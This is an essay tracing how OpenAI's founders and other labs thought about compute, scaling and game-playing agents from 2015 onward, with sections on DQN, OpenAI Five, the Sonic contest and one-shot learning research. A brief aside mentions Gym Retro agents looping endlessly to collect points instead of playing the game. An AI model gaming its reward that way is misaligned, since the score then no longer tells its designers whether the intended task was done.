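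Most of the argument depends on the sixth step. Sutskever thought several key ideas were still missing. Nobody knew how to teach a system to count, then to multiply, and then to solve word problems, with each skill building on the last. Nobody knew how to make a system curious, train it to discover deep causes as a scientist does, or get it to apply familiar concepts in an unfamiliar situation. He expected fast hardware to lead to the answers because "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found", and compared this to physicists, who would quickly figure out the universe if they had a large enough particle accelerator. The comparison only partly supports him, because large accelerators have confirmed a great deal of physics but left major questions open, and no one knows how large an accelerator would settle them.

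In this argument, compute thus speeds up the search for the algorithm and then runs the final system. In Branwen's terms, this is closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one, because researchers still have to find the right method before size helps. Sutskever cited a recent Google project that used 100 times the usual compute to design an image classifier automatically, a job that normally takes a lot of researchers' time. This suggests that he thought of compute partly as a replacement for human ingenuity. But he also wrote that OpenAI's bottleneck was the number of smart people trying out ideas.

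Sutskever's plan of July 2017 did not depend on human data. He listed four things that OpenAI needed: the best results each year, more GPUs, more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. He did not ask for text, images or recordings, which agents in a simulation don't need. Like AlphaGo Zero three months later, the plan was a bet on a lot of compute and very little human data. In November 2015, Musk had offered huge amounts of sensor recordings from Tesla's cars, but nothing in Sutskever's plan would have used them.

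The fifth and sixth steps also imply that AGI would arrive suddenly. From about 2021 the hardware would be sufficient and only the algorithm would be missing, a hardware overhang lasting two to four years. Someone who expected AGI to need enormous computers could therefore also expect it to arrive overnight. Sutskever wrote of "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after a night's training.

### What the hardware would cost

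Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He put the purchase at no more than $12 million and the running costs at $5 to 6 million over the next year. Together these came to about half of OpenAI's 2017 income of roughly $33 million, but they were small beside Google's resources. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs, over 160 times as many as OpenAI.

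He saw reason to believe that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". That is about 300 times OpenAI's income in 2017, so he was telling a donor that donations would not be enough. It was also an unusually specific estimate for its time. Anyone who expected a clever algorithm to run on an ordinary computer would have thought the figure absurd.

Musk's estimate that competing would take billions of dollars a year has turned out too low. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a funding round of $122 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. The comparison is a little unfair, since much of this money pays for running models for customers and not for building AGI. One reason for the error may be the fourth step of the argument, in which hardware gets ten times faster every year. At that rate, it would have become 10,000 times faster by July 2021. Nvidia's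 leading chip for training went from about 21 trillion operations a second in mid-2017 to 312 trillion in mid-2021, a factor of 15, by the company's own specifications for low-precision arithmetic. Laboratories made up much of the difference by buying more chips, which costs far more than waiting for faster ones.

OpenAI also tried to get special hardware, and in July 2017 it was preparing to negotiate a merger with Cerebras, a young company designing a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. Brockman wrote that year that exclusive access would give OpenAI an overwhelming advantage over Google, and testified in 2026 that these chips were "the compute we thought we were going to need", according to Glitchwire's unsigned article *What OpenAI saw in Cerebras*. He owned Cerebras shares while he argued for the deal. Under questioning, he said he had told colleagues about them but had not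 told Musk directly, according to The Indian Express. His shares are a reason to discount his enthusiasm for Cerebras, but hardly a reason to discount the general belief in compute, which Sutskever had explained in June without mentioning the company.

### How the forecasts fared

Sutskever also made four forecasts in his July email about what AI should achieve within three years, by July 2020. They are easier to check than the forecast of AGI itself because they don't depend on a definition of AGI.

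| Forecast for July 2020 | Position in July 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | OpenAI's robot hand had solved a Rubik's cube in October 2019, but succeeded only 20% of the time when the cube was fully scrambled | Still unsolved in late 2026 |
| AI proves a long-standing open theorem | No neural network had done so | AI had proved several by 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | AI was not yet competitive | In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems of the world finals for university teams, one more than the best human team |
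| Convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test | Close: GPT-3 had come out weeks earlier and could keep up a short conversation | ChatGPT followed in November 2022 |

Two of the forecasts came true about five or six years late, and one has not come true yet. Only the chatbots arrived roughly on time, and they came from training on vast amounts of human text, which Sutskever's plan did not include. That forecast was good, but the reasoning behind it explains little of its success. Robotics was the field best suited to his plan, since OpenAI trained its robot hand in simulation. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, and Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said in 2021 that a shortage of data had held the work back.

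Sutskever's shorter-term forecasts were similarly uneven. On 12 June he promised to solve one-against-one Dota in a month, and OpenAI's program beat top professionals on 11 August. On 12 July he promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) by the end of August, but researchers still haven't solved them. On 20 July he wrote that a physical robot hand would solve the Rubik's cube in September, which took two years longer than he predicted. He was nearly right about Dota, for which OpenAI could generate unlimited experience, but much too optimistic about problems that involved the real world.

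Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that Brockman declared the AGI era open in September 2026. If we accept this, the forecast of mid-2023 to mid-2025 was one to three years too early, which is very good for a prediction made in 2017. However, Brockman runs a company that profits from the declaration, and Abdullahi notes that major questions remain. Whatever the right date, the forecast was much more accurate than the reasoning behind it. Hardware improved far more slowly than Sutskever expected, companies spent far more money, and the method was different.

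### From the Dota victory to Musk's departure

On the evening of the Dota victory, Musk wrote to the others that it was "Time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win the triggering event. The step was to create a company that could take investments. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, summarised a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever on 28 August. They wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Zilis suggested that an initial $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. These notes are second-hand, but Zilis was writing privately to Musk and said she was not arguing for any of it.

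The talks broke down in September over who would control the company. Brockman and Sutskever feared that one person could end up with absolute control of AGI, and Musk ended the discussions. Nobody in these letters disputes that OpenAI needed far more compute, so we can learn little from the quarrel about competing theories of AI. It does show that all four founders took AGI seriously enough to fight over who would own it.

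On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founding member who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a chart of paper submissions to a leading conference, on which Google was far ahead. Musk forwarded it to the OpenAI founders, saying that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening with a three-year plan in which OpenAI had to build custom hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team.

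Brockman named self-play in a competitive environment with many agents as "a credible path" for the software, and said that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. He also wrote that OpenAI had identified a few limitations in deep learning that were "barriers to learning from human levels of experience". OpenAI, which would soon train GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words, was hoping for systems that learn from about as much experience as a person has. Brockman then listed ten breakthroughs from the previous five years, including AlphaZero, Dota, the Atari agent and several image generators. The list did not include the transformer, which Google researchers had published seven months earlier and which OpenAI would use in GPT-1, released less than five months later.

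Karpathy went further than either of them, writing to Musk late that night that compute would be necessary "(and possibly even sufficient) to reach AGI". He argued that progress came mainly from compute, data and infrastructure, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since about the 1990s. Anyone could copy a published algorithm almost at once, he said, but it would achieve little without scale. Of all the emails, this one comes closest to the fourth claim, and unlike Sutskever's plan it includes data. Karpathy expressed the view as a strong suspicion and gave no curve or estimate. He also used it to argue that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and fund its work from Tesla's revenue, which would have suited Tesla, his employer. Musk forwarded the email and called it exactly right.

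Musk left the board three weeks later. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell, head of the company that makes Dota 2, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could muster the resources to counter Google, and that Tesla had billions of dollars a year to build hardware. On 26 December he wrote to the founders that OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in execution and resources was "0%. Not 1%." He said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

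Musk's reasoning was about competition, so his demand for billions was not an early statement of the scaling hypothesis. He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, the rocket company that he considered hopelessly behind his own. He could have wanted the money to keep up with Google's salaries and computers without having any opinion on whether larger networks become generally intelligent. Altman did not dispute the need for money. According to The Verge, he answered that OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the capital, but was not executing fast enough.

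### Language enters late

Nine days before Musk's warning, Altman had sent him an update on OpenAI's research. Most of it is about Dota, robot hands, and agents that build simple structures and play laser tag together. In a short passage on language, Altman wrote that OpenAI was making fast progress and that he hoped its models could write short stories and hold a good dialogue within a year. He also hoped that "this unsupervised learning" would lead to models that do hard things, such as interpreting images without ever making a mistake that a person would not make.

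This is the first report to Musk of progress on language models in *OpenAI Email Archives*, and it came six months after GPT-1 and two months before GPT-2. By then someone at OpenAI had clearly begun to take the third claim seriously, since Altman expected learning from unlabelled data to bring conceptual understanding. OpenAI redacted the sentences between his remark about stories and his remark about unsupervised learning. Those sentences might have shown how large a plan was behind the remarks. The archive also contains no emails by Alec Radford, the lead author of GPT-1, or by the other researchers who worked on language. They may have believed in scaling long before Altman mentioned it to Musk, who had already left the board. The emails show what the founders told each other and Musk, but they are poor evidence of what the whole laboratory thought.

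### What OpenAI later said it had realised

*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, March 2024) gives a simpler account, in which the founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would require vast quantities of compute. They began to calculate how much, and all understood that they would need billions of dollars a year. The December 2024 post repeats the date and attributes the realisation to progress on Dota.

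The emails support the substance of this account better than its details. Sutskever did conclude in 2017 that compute was essential, and he linked this to Dota. But the first email to make the point dates from June and is a request for ten times as many GPUs, not for billions of dollars. The first large figure, a total of less than $10 billion, appears in July, along with a request for at most $18 million for the coming year. "Billions per year" doesn't appear in the archive until December 2018, in an email from Musk. The archive has no emails between September 2016 and June 2017, so the founders may well have discussed the matter earlier, by phone or in person. Still, an earlier email would have helped OpenAI's case, so the company had good reason to publish one if it existed.

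In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) states that in 2018 its board considered a structure that could attract $10 billion, the amount that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought AGI would require. OpenAI also states there that it learned from Dota that more compute, with a general learning algorithm, improved performance "seemingly without limit". But in June 2017 Sutskever had reported only that adding compute increased performance, and a month later he was still listing the ideas that a general algorithm lacked. The counterclaims omit those missing ideas, which makes the founders' belief in compute look more complete than it was.

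At the 2026 trial, Sutskever told the jury that the realisation after Dota was that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", because the brain is a big computer too, with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections. Altman said that Dota had shown that reinforcement learning could take on an enormously complex task. Both statements fit the letters of 2017, when reinforcement learning was the method OpenAI believed in.

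Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that when OpenAI asked Microsoft for support after Musk's departure, it said its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing resources, WTOP News reports. Most people at Microsoft were very sceptical, Scott said, but the company invested $1 billion in 2019. By his account, OpenAI was now asking for data as well as computers, which Sutskever had not done when he wrote to Musk in the summer of 2017.

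## Research programmes built on games

When Sutskever called self-play a key path to AGI in June 2017, several laboratories were already working on it. Between about 2013 and 2019, much of the research openly aimed at AGI consisted of teaching agents to play games. A research project takes money and years of staff time, so it is better evidence of what a laboratory expected than a remark in an interview. The evidence isn't perfect, because games also attract publicity and give researchers a common test, but the laboratories also explained why they chose games.

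### Why games looked like the road to AGI

Games supply experience cheaply. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a game day and night, and nobody comes to harm when the agent loses. The score tells the agent how well it is doing, so nobody has to label anything. And because games differ so much from each other, researchers hoped that an algorithm able to learn many of them could learn anything. (The score can mislead, though. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) describes agents that ran in endless loops to collect points and never got on with the game.)

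In June 2016, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk signed *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016), a research plan to build a household robot, an agent that understands language, and a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. The founders called games "virtual mini-worlds" and expected that learning them quickly and well would take significant advances in reinforcement learning. They also warned that "our current ideas will not be enough". For language, where scaling would succeed first, they expected to develop new learning algorithms and paradigms.

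In late 2016, four of the best-funded AI laboratories were investing in simulated worlds. Jack Clark (2016) argued in *Import AI* that AI's new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". Data was commonly believed to be the crucial fuel, which Clark said used to be true. Clark worked at OpenAI and was announcing one of its products, but also listed what rivals had built or planned. Facebook and DeepMind were turning StarCraft games into test environments for AI, and Microsoft had done the same with Minecraft.

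### How DeepMind's Atari agent learns

DeepMind's Atari agent of 2013, known as DQN, made this programme look feasible. It learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In words, an action is worth what it earns at once plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it. The network's estimates are wrong at first. Training takes a move that the agent really made, works out the right-hand side from what happened next, and shifts the parameters to bring the estimate closer to it. Repeated millions of times, this carries information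 about a reward back to the moves that led to it.

Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, which makes training unstable, so Mnih and colleagues stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them. The agent moved at random at first, then did so less and less often. During training, every gain in score counted as +1 and every loss as −1, which allowed the same settings to work across games but hid the difference between large and small rewards. Each agent trained on 10 million frames, or about two or eight days of continuous play, depending on whether the count includes frames the agent skipped. In 2015 DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature* that covered 49 games, with about 38 days of play for each.

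For each game, the researchers trained a new network from random starting values. They could use the same training method across games, but what an agent learned in one game did not carry over to the next. In March 2016, Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the field was showing "general approaches for building narrow systems". Brundage thought that learning that carries over between tasks had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to the Atari or AlphaGo results.

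### DeepMind's strategy, from inside and outside

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen interprets DeepMind as following a weak scaling hypothesis, inventing the brain's modules one at a time. On this view, an agent as intelligent as a rat would already contain most of what mattered, and human intelligence would be more of the same. Branwen thought this explained why DeepMind kept refining its agents on Atari and a set of 3D tasks instead of staking the company on one enormous model.

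Branwen was an outsider writing after GPT-3, but DeepMind's own researchers had written about their approach in 2017. In "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence", DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and three colleagues argued that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, and that studying it can suggest new algorithms. They traced DQN's store of past frames to the way the brain replays memories. Among the abilities that AI still lacked, they listed learning from few examples, transferring knowledge between tasks, and planning by imagining what would happen. The paper supports Branwen's claim that DeepMind was looking for missing algorithms. It gives less support to the idea of a strict module-by-module plan, because it treats the brain as a source of ideas rather than a design to copy. Compute plays little part in the argument, though DeepMind was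 using a great deal of it on Go at the time.

*Agent57* (2020), a product of this strategy, was published two months before GPT-3 and presented the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. The agent combined several earlier inventions, including a memory, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and what *Learning to Play* calls a meta-controller, which chose how much the agent should explore. This looks very much like the weak scaling hypothesis in practice. But the agent also needed a very large amount of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in the game Alien it scored about 3,100 after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion, which is about 48 years of play at 60 frames a second. A newer DeepMind agent scored about 84,000 after 1 billion frames, so in this case a better algorithm replaced a good deal of experience.

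### Universe, and why it failed

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform that let an agent use more than a thousand games, along with web browsers and other programs, through the screen, keyboard and mouse. In *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could learn from experience in many domains and apply it to new problems in robotics, language "and whatever else". Brockman said that an agent that did well across a diverse enough collection must have learned something general.

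Brockman's argument resembles the one Branwen later made for text, so by 2016 OpenAI had a version of the third claim, that broad training yields general abilities. OpenAI applied the idea to games and web pages, and expected to need a new algorithm to make it work.

Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that Universe would lead to general AI. An agent that learns by trial and error makes a huge number of errors, which is acceptable in a game but not in a school. "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions," she said.

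Universe failed before anyone could test that objection. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) explains that its environments ran only in real time, without waiting for the agent, and that reading a game's state off the screen was unreliable. OpenAI couldn't get good results from Universe and marked the code as deprecated in favour of Gym Retro, a new platform for old console games.

Karpathy, who had worked on the part of Universe in which agents operated web pages, gave a deeper reason in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a form, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. Karpathy thinks such agents needed what a language model learns in pretraining, and that the whole turn to games was "a misstep". The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI fixed the engineering, but better engineering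 could not have helped an agent that never earned a reward. Karpathy also remembers being suspicious of games at the time, though hindsight may have strengthened that memory.

### The Sonic contest

OpenAI used Gym Retro to test directly whether agents could apply what they had learned to new levels of a game. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) took 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games and set 11 aside for testing. An algorithm could train on the other 47 without limit, but had only a million timesteps, about 18 hours of play, on each test level. An agent earned 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. Its score was the average over all attempts, so it had to learn fast to do well.

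They compared two standard algorithms, PPO and Rainbow. PPO directly adjusts how likely the agent is to take each action, and Rainbow is a refined version of DQN. They also wrote a simple script called JERK, which takes no input from the screen. It runs right, jumps at random, and repeats whichever sequences of buttons have earned the most reward.

| Player | Average score on the test levels |
|---|---|
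| People | 7,438 |
| PPO, after practice on the training levels | 3,128 |
| Rainbow, after practice on the training levels | 2,969 |
| Rainbow, no practice | 2,749 |
| JERK | 1,904 |
| PPO, no practice | 1,489 |

The four human players had two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each test level, and still scored more than twice as much as the best algorithm. Practice on the training levels doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8%. Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that their best result with this practice was not much better than their best without it. A script that ignored the screen also beat PPO when PPO had no such practice, which suggests that the algorithm had learned little about what the screen showed.

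OpenAI then opened the search for the missing algorithm to the public, with new levels for the final test. According to OpenAI, 229 teams submitted solutions over two months. The winners used a tuned version of OpenAI's own practised PPO and scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, only 15% more than the 4,070 OpenAI's version got on the same levels. The team in second place used Rainbow without practice on other levels, after finding that practice made it worse.

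The contest is weak evidence that no such algorithm existed, because it lasted only two months and its top prizes were trophies. The experiment may also have been too small for transfer to appear. Branwen points to later results from simple games with computer-generated levels, in which agents trained on hundreds of levels failed on new ones, while agents trained on thousands began to handle them. On that evidence, 47 levels were far too few. Nichol and colleagues suggested several ideas to try next, including the transformer, and two months later OpenAI released GPT-1, a transformer trained on text.

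### From games to scale

Brundage had already seen AlphaGo as a case of scaling. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs to choose its moves. Extra hardware alone raised its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly from amateur to professional. At a gap of 800 points, the stronger player should win about 99 games in 100. The day before the match against Lee Sedol, Brundage published an extrapolation suggesting that more hardware or thinking time might be enough to reach Lee's level. AlphaGo won by four games to one. The forecast was specific, but DeepMind had also improved the program, so the win doesn't show that hardware was enough. The Elo gains also came from compute used during play, so they are weak evidence of what training a larger network for longer would do.

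AlphaZero learned chess without human games, by playing about 44 million games against itself. It generated them in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Once trained, it searched far more selectively than a conventional program, so someone who looked only at the finished player might have called it efficient. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for its opponent, Stockfish.

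The clearest case was Dota 2. On 25 June 2018, three days after publishing the results of the Sonic contest, OpenAI (2018) announced *OpenAI Five*, a team of five neural networks that had begun to beat amateur human teams at the game. The system trained with PPO on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

A game of Dota lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 moves, so the agent must connect a move with a reward that may come much later. OpenAI's researchers, like most in the field, had believed that this would require a new kind of algorithm. The leading candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the agent sets goals for another. Instead, they used an existing algorithm, PPO, and raised its discount factor, γ, until a reward five minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one. In the original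 work on PPO, the longest delay at which a reward kept half its value was half a second. OpenAI wrote that long-term planning had emerged "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations upon starting the project".

OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018. OpenAI then gave it eight times as much training compute, and the new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions two games to none. By then it had played about 45,000 years of Dota. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) put its training at about 770 petaflop/s-days, two-fifths of OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI Five then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though opponents abandoned more than 3,000 of those.

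| System | Experience in training | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | 2 to 8 days of play per game | The score |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 5 million games of Go | The rules |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 44 million games of chess | The rules |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 45,000 years of Dota | Rewards for useful steps, scripted purchases |
| Agent57 (2020) | Up to 48 years of play per game | The score |

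OpenAI Five learned without human games, but it still relied on human knowledge. It received the state of the game as a list of numbers, and could play only 17 of 117 characters. It also earned rewards for things that good players care about, such as gold and kills. An earlier OpenAI agent, which played the simpler one-against-one game, learned about ten times more slowly when it was rewarded only for winning.

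### How far observers should have moved

Alex Irpan (2018), who worked on reinforcement learning, had been sceptical that faster computers were all AI lacked, and had put the contributions of hardware and software at about 50-50. After the Dota result, he leaned towards 60-40 in favour of hardware. The long time horizon surprised him most, because he had expected it to require something beyond PPO. He saw similar evidence in the Sonic contest, whose winners had also used tuned versions of ordinary algorithms. In his experience, everyone in reinforcement learning eventually decides that the field must solve hierarchical learning and exploration, then finds both extremely hard, and the alternative is to add more GPUs.

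There was a good case for caution, because all these systems depended on a program that could generate unlimited experience and score it. Brockman included this condition when he told PCGamesInsider.biz that "there's no barrier" if you have a simulation of the problem and can run it at large enough scale. Most valuable problems have no such simulation. An agent could not, for example, practise medicine for 45,000 years. OpenAI conceded after the final that so much experience could be impractical outside a game, and named reducing it as a next challenge. It had trained a robot hand in simulation and then used it on real objects, but a hand turning a block is much easier to simulate than a hospital.

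Even within Dota, adding variety slowed learning. When OpenAI raised the number of characters to 25, the agent improved too slowly to reach professional level in time for the final. Learning Dota gave the agent no skill outside the game, though it could cooperate with human teammates without having trained for that. These results support the claim that more data and compute help. They offer only hints that broad training yields new abilities, and they do not show that scale is the main way to reach AGI.

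The case for moving further rests on the researchers' surprise. Experienced people had chosen a problem they thought current algorithms could not solve, and a current algorithm solved it once they made it large enough. An observer could reasonably have trusted researchers less when they next said that a problem needed a new idea, including in language. Branwen, commenting on Reddit as gwern, listed what OpenAI Five had managed without, including search, a model of the game, curiosity and hierarchy, but also remarked that its sample efficiency looked horrible.

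One success is still thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially as OpenAI had selected a problem that it could simulate. Irpan's modest shift seems about right for June 2018. Scaling in these cases required plentiful experience, and a simulator is only one way to get it. Language didn't need one, because the internet held an enormous amount of human writing, and a model could learn by predicting each next word and checking it against the text. An observer could not have learned from Dota that this would produce general abilities, but it was a mistake to conclude that scaling worked only for games.

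### Generalist agents after 2020

DeepMind kept working towards an agent that could play any game. In 2021 it trained agents in XLand, a system that generated hundreds of thousands of different games in simple 3D worlds. The agents could make a reasonable attempt at games they had never met, such as hide and seek. The Sonic contest was meant to produce the same kind of generalisation with 47 levels. DeepMind still used reinforcement learning, but trained its agents on a much wider variety of games.

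Gato (2022) was a transformer that used the same set of about 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was the single agent that OpenAI's founders had wanted in 2016. Gato was competent at hundreds of tasks but excelled at few. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of other agents, many of which researchers had first trained on one task each.

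DeepMind's SIMA (2024) followed short plain-language instructions in several commercial video games, using only the screen, keyboard and mouse, as agents in Universe were meant to. It learned from recordings of people playing. On average, a version trained on all the games but one did nearly as well on the missing game as an agent trained only on that game. SIMA 2, in November 2025, added Gemini, Google's large language model, and roughly doubled the first version's success rate. In 2016 Sutskever had expected an algorithm developed on games to go on to master language, whereas SIMA 2 used a model trained largely on language to get better at games.

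## Experiments on learning from little data

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota before it beat the world champions. Some researchers took numbers like this as evidence that AI still lacked an essential idea, since people grasp a new video game within minutes and recognise an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once. From 2015, several groups measured this difference between people and programs and tried to build programs that learn as quickly as people do. Their papers contain the most careful versions of the expectation that researchers would reach AGI with little data, and they include tests that later systems could pass or fail.

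### One drawing of a letter

In December 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* in *Science*. They had collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. They built a model that learns a new character from a single drawing, which is known as one-shot learning.

The model, Bayesian program learning (BPL), treats a character as a small program for drawing it. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each stroke from short pen movements, and fixes where each stroke begins in relation to the earlier ones. Running it with a little random wobble produces a new drawing, much as a person never writes a letter twice in quite the same way. For a character ψ, one act of drawing it θ, and the resulting image I,

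P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ).

The first factor is how plausible the program is as a character, the second is how far the writer's pen movements depart from it, and the third is how those movements appear as ink on the page. BPL estimates much of this from recordings of people drawing 964 characters from 30 alphabets. Given one image from an unfamiliar alphabet, it proposes several programs that could have drawn the image and refines the most promising. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, it refits those programs to the second image and computes how probable that image is, given the first.

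In the main test, the learner gets one image of a new character and must find its match among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing fails 95% of the time.

| Learner | Errors, 30 practice alphabets | Errors, 5 practice alphabets (two selections) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| People | 4.5% | not applicable |
| Neural network built for one-shot matching | 8.0% | not tested |
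| Ordinary image network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |

The people answered quickly and for no bonus, so they could probably have done better than 4.5%. BPL could also draw new versions of a character. When judges compared these with human drawings, they correctly identified the machine's 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

BPL needed few examples because its designers built in knowledge of how people write. They specified that characters are made of pen strokes, and they gave it recorded pen movements, which the neural networks did not get. When Lake and colleagues restricted BPL to a single stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%, about the same as the ordinary network's. To extend the method to faces or sentences, somebody would have to work out how those come about. BPL was therefore far from a single algorithm that learns everything, and Lake and colleagues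 didn't claim otherwise. They argued for three principles: building concepts from reusable parts, modelling the causes behind the data, and using earlier learning to speed up later learning.

Machine-learning researchers took up Omniglot eagerly but mostly made it easier. They often drew the 20 characters from different alphabets, and rotated the training characters to get four times as many. Three years later, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed the results in *The Omniglot challenge*. A leading type of network had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier version, 13.7% on the original, and about 30% when trained on only five alphabets. Another network reached 1.5% on characters from a single alphabet, better than people, but it had trained on rotated and distorted copies. Lake and colleagues thought this fell short of human learning, though most engineers would count it as a success.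 They pointed out that most people know only one or a few alphabets, and that no new system had attempted all five of their tasks, which included inventing characters.

BPL's lead in recognition did not last. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) describes a neural network that compares parts of two images with each other. The network beat both people and BPL on the original task without the added images. Its designers also built in some structure, though much less than a theory of handwriting.

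### The captcha solver

Vicarious, a company in San Francisco, hoped that the same approach would lead to general AI. In 2017 it published the Recursive Cortical Network, whose design borrows from the visual cortex. Vicarious built in the assumptions that objects are separate from their backgrounds and that an object's outline is separate from its surface. It called this kind of built-in structure "scaffolding" and contrasted it with the fashion for learning from scratch.

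The company tested it on captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. The model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, compared with 87.4% for people, according to Inside Science. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* reports that it also beat deep neural networks on a test of reading text in photographs, with a three-hundredth of the training data. Co-founder Dileep George told Live Science that the result was "definitely a small step" toward general AI.

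The network also had a 7.3% error rate on Lake's original Omniglot test. That was the best result of any brain-inspired network in the 2019 review, but more than twice BPL's error rate. Vicarious's assumptions about objects in general helped less than BPL's assumptions about handwriting. Reaching AGI this way would have required finding assumptions that were both broad and powerful. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought Vicarious in 2022.

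### Thirty-eight days of Frostbite

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) examined DeepMind's Atari agent, DQN, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, using the game Frostbite as their example. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and geese. Building the igloo takes many jumps, so a good player must plan.

DeepMind had trained DQN on 200 million frames of each game, which at 60 frames a second is about 926 hours of play (the paper gives 924). The professional player DeepMind compared it with had practised for about two hours. DQN had over 460 times as much experience but scored less than 10% of what the player did. Improved versions of DQN later reached 83% and 96% of the player's score. One of these was barely above random play after two hours, at 19% after 116 hours, and at 46% after 231.

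Two of the paper's authors also tried the game. They watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, practised for at most 20 minutes, and then scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in single sessions. The professional had averaged 4,335.

Frostbite is an extreme case, because DQN had particular trouble with it but played at or above human level in 29 of the 49 games. Lake and colleagues also printed a deeper objection from a reviewer of their paper. The reviewer wrote that people bring years of experience with related problems, while DQN "is starting completely from scratch", so the two are not really solving the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and the challenge is to give a machine comparable prior knowledge.

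They proposed that this knowledge include an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, which infants have very early, and left open whether designers should build it in or networks should learn it from related tasks. They predicted that future neural networks would look very different, not that neural networks would fail. That prediction is compatible with the first of the four claims (more data and compute help) but fits poorly with the fourth (adding them is the main way to reach AGI).

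They also listed goals that a person could adopt at once, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. DQN would have needed retraining for each. This complaint seems to me the more important half of the paper, because an agent could learn a game in as few hours as a person does without getting any better at switching goals.

### Atari in two hours

In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced a standard test of how well agents learn from little play, now known as Atari 100k. An agent may make 100,000 moves in each of 26 games. Each move lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, a five-hundredth of what DQN had. Researchers convert the scores to a common scale, where random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%.

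Kaiser's agent learned to predict the next frames and rewards from the game so far, then practised inside its predictions, which required only compute. Its median score was about 14%. Two years later, Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which builds on a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules of a game itself. They trained it to make its prediction of the next situation match what followed, and to predict the total reward over several moves, which is easier than predicting exactly when each reward will come. EfficientZero's median score was 109% and its mean was 194%. It beat the human tester on at least half of the games with the same two hours of practice.

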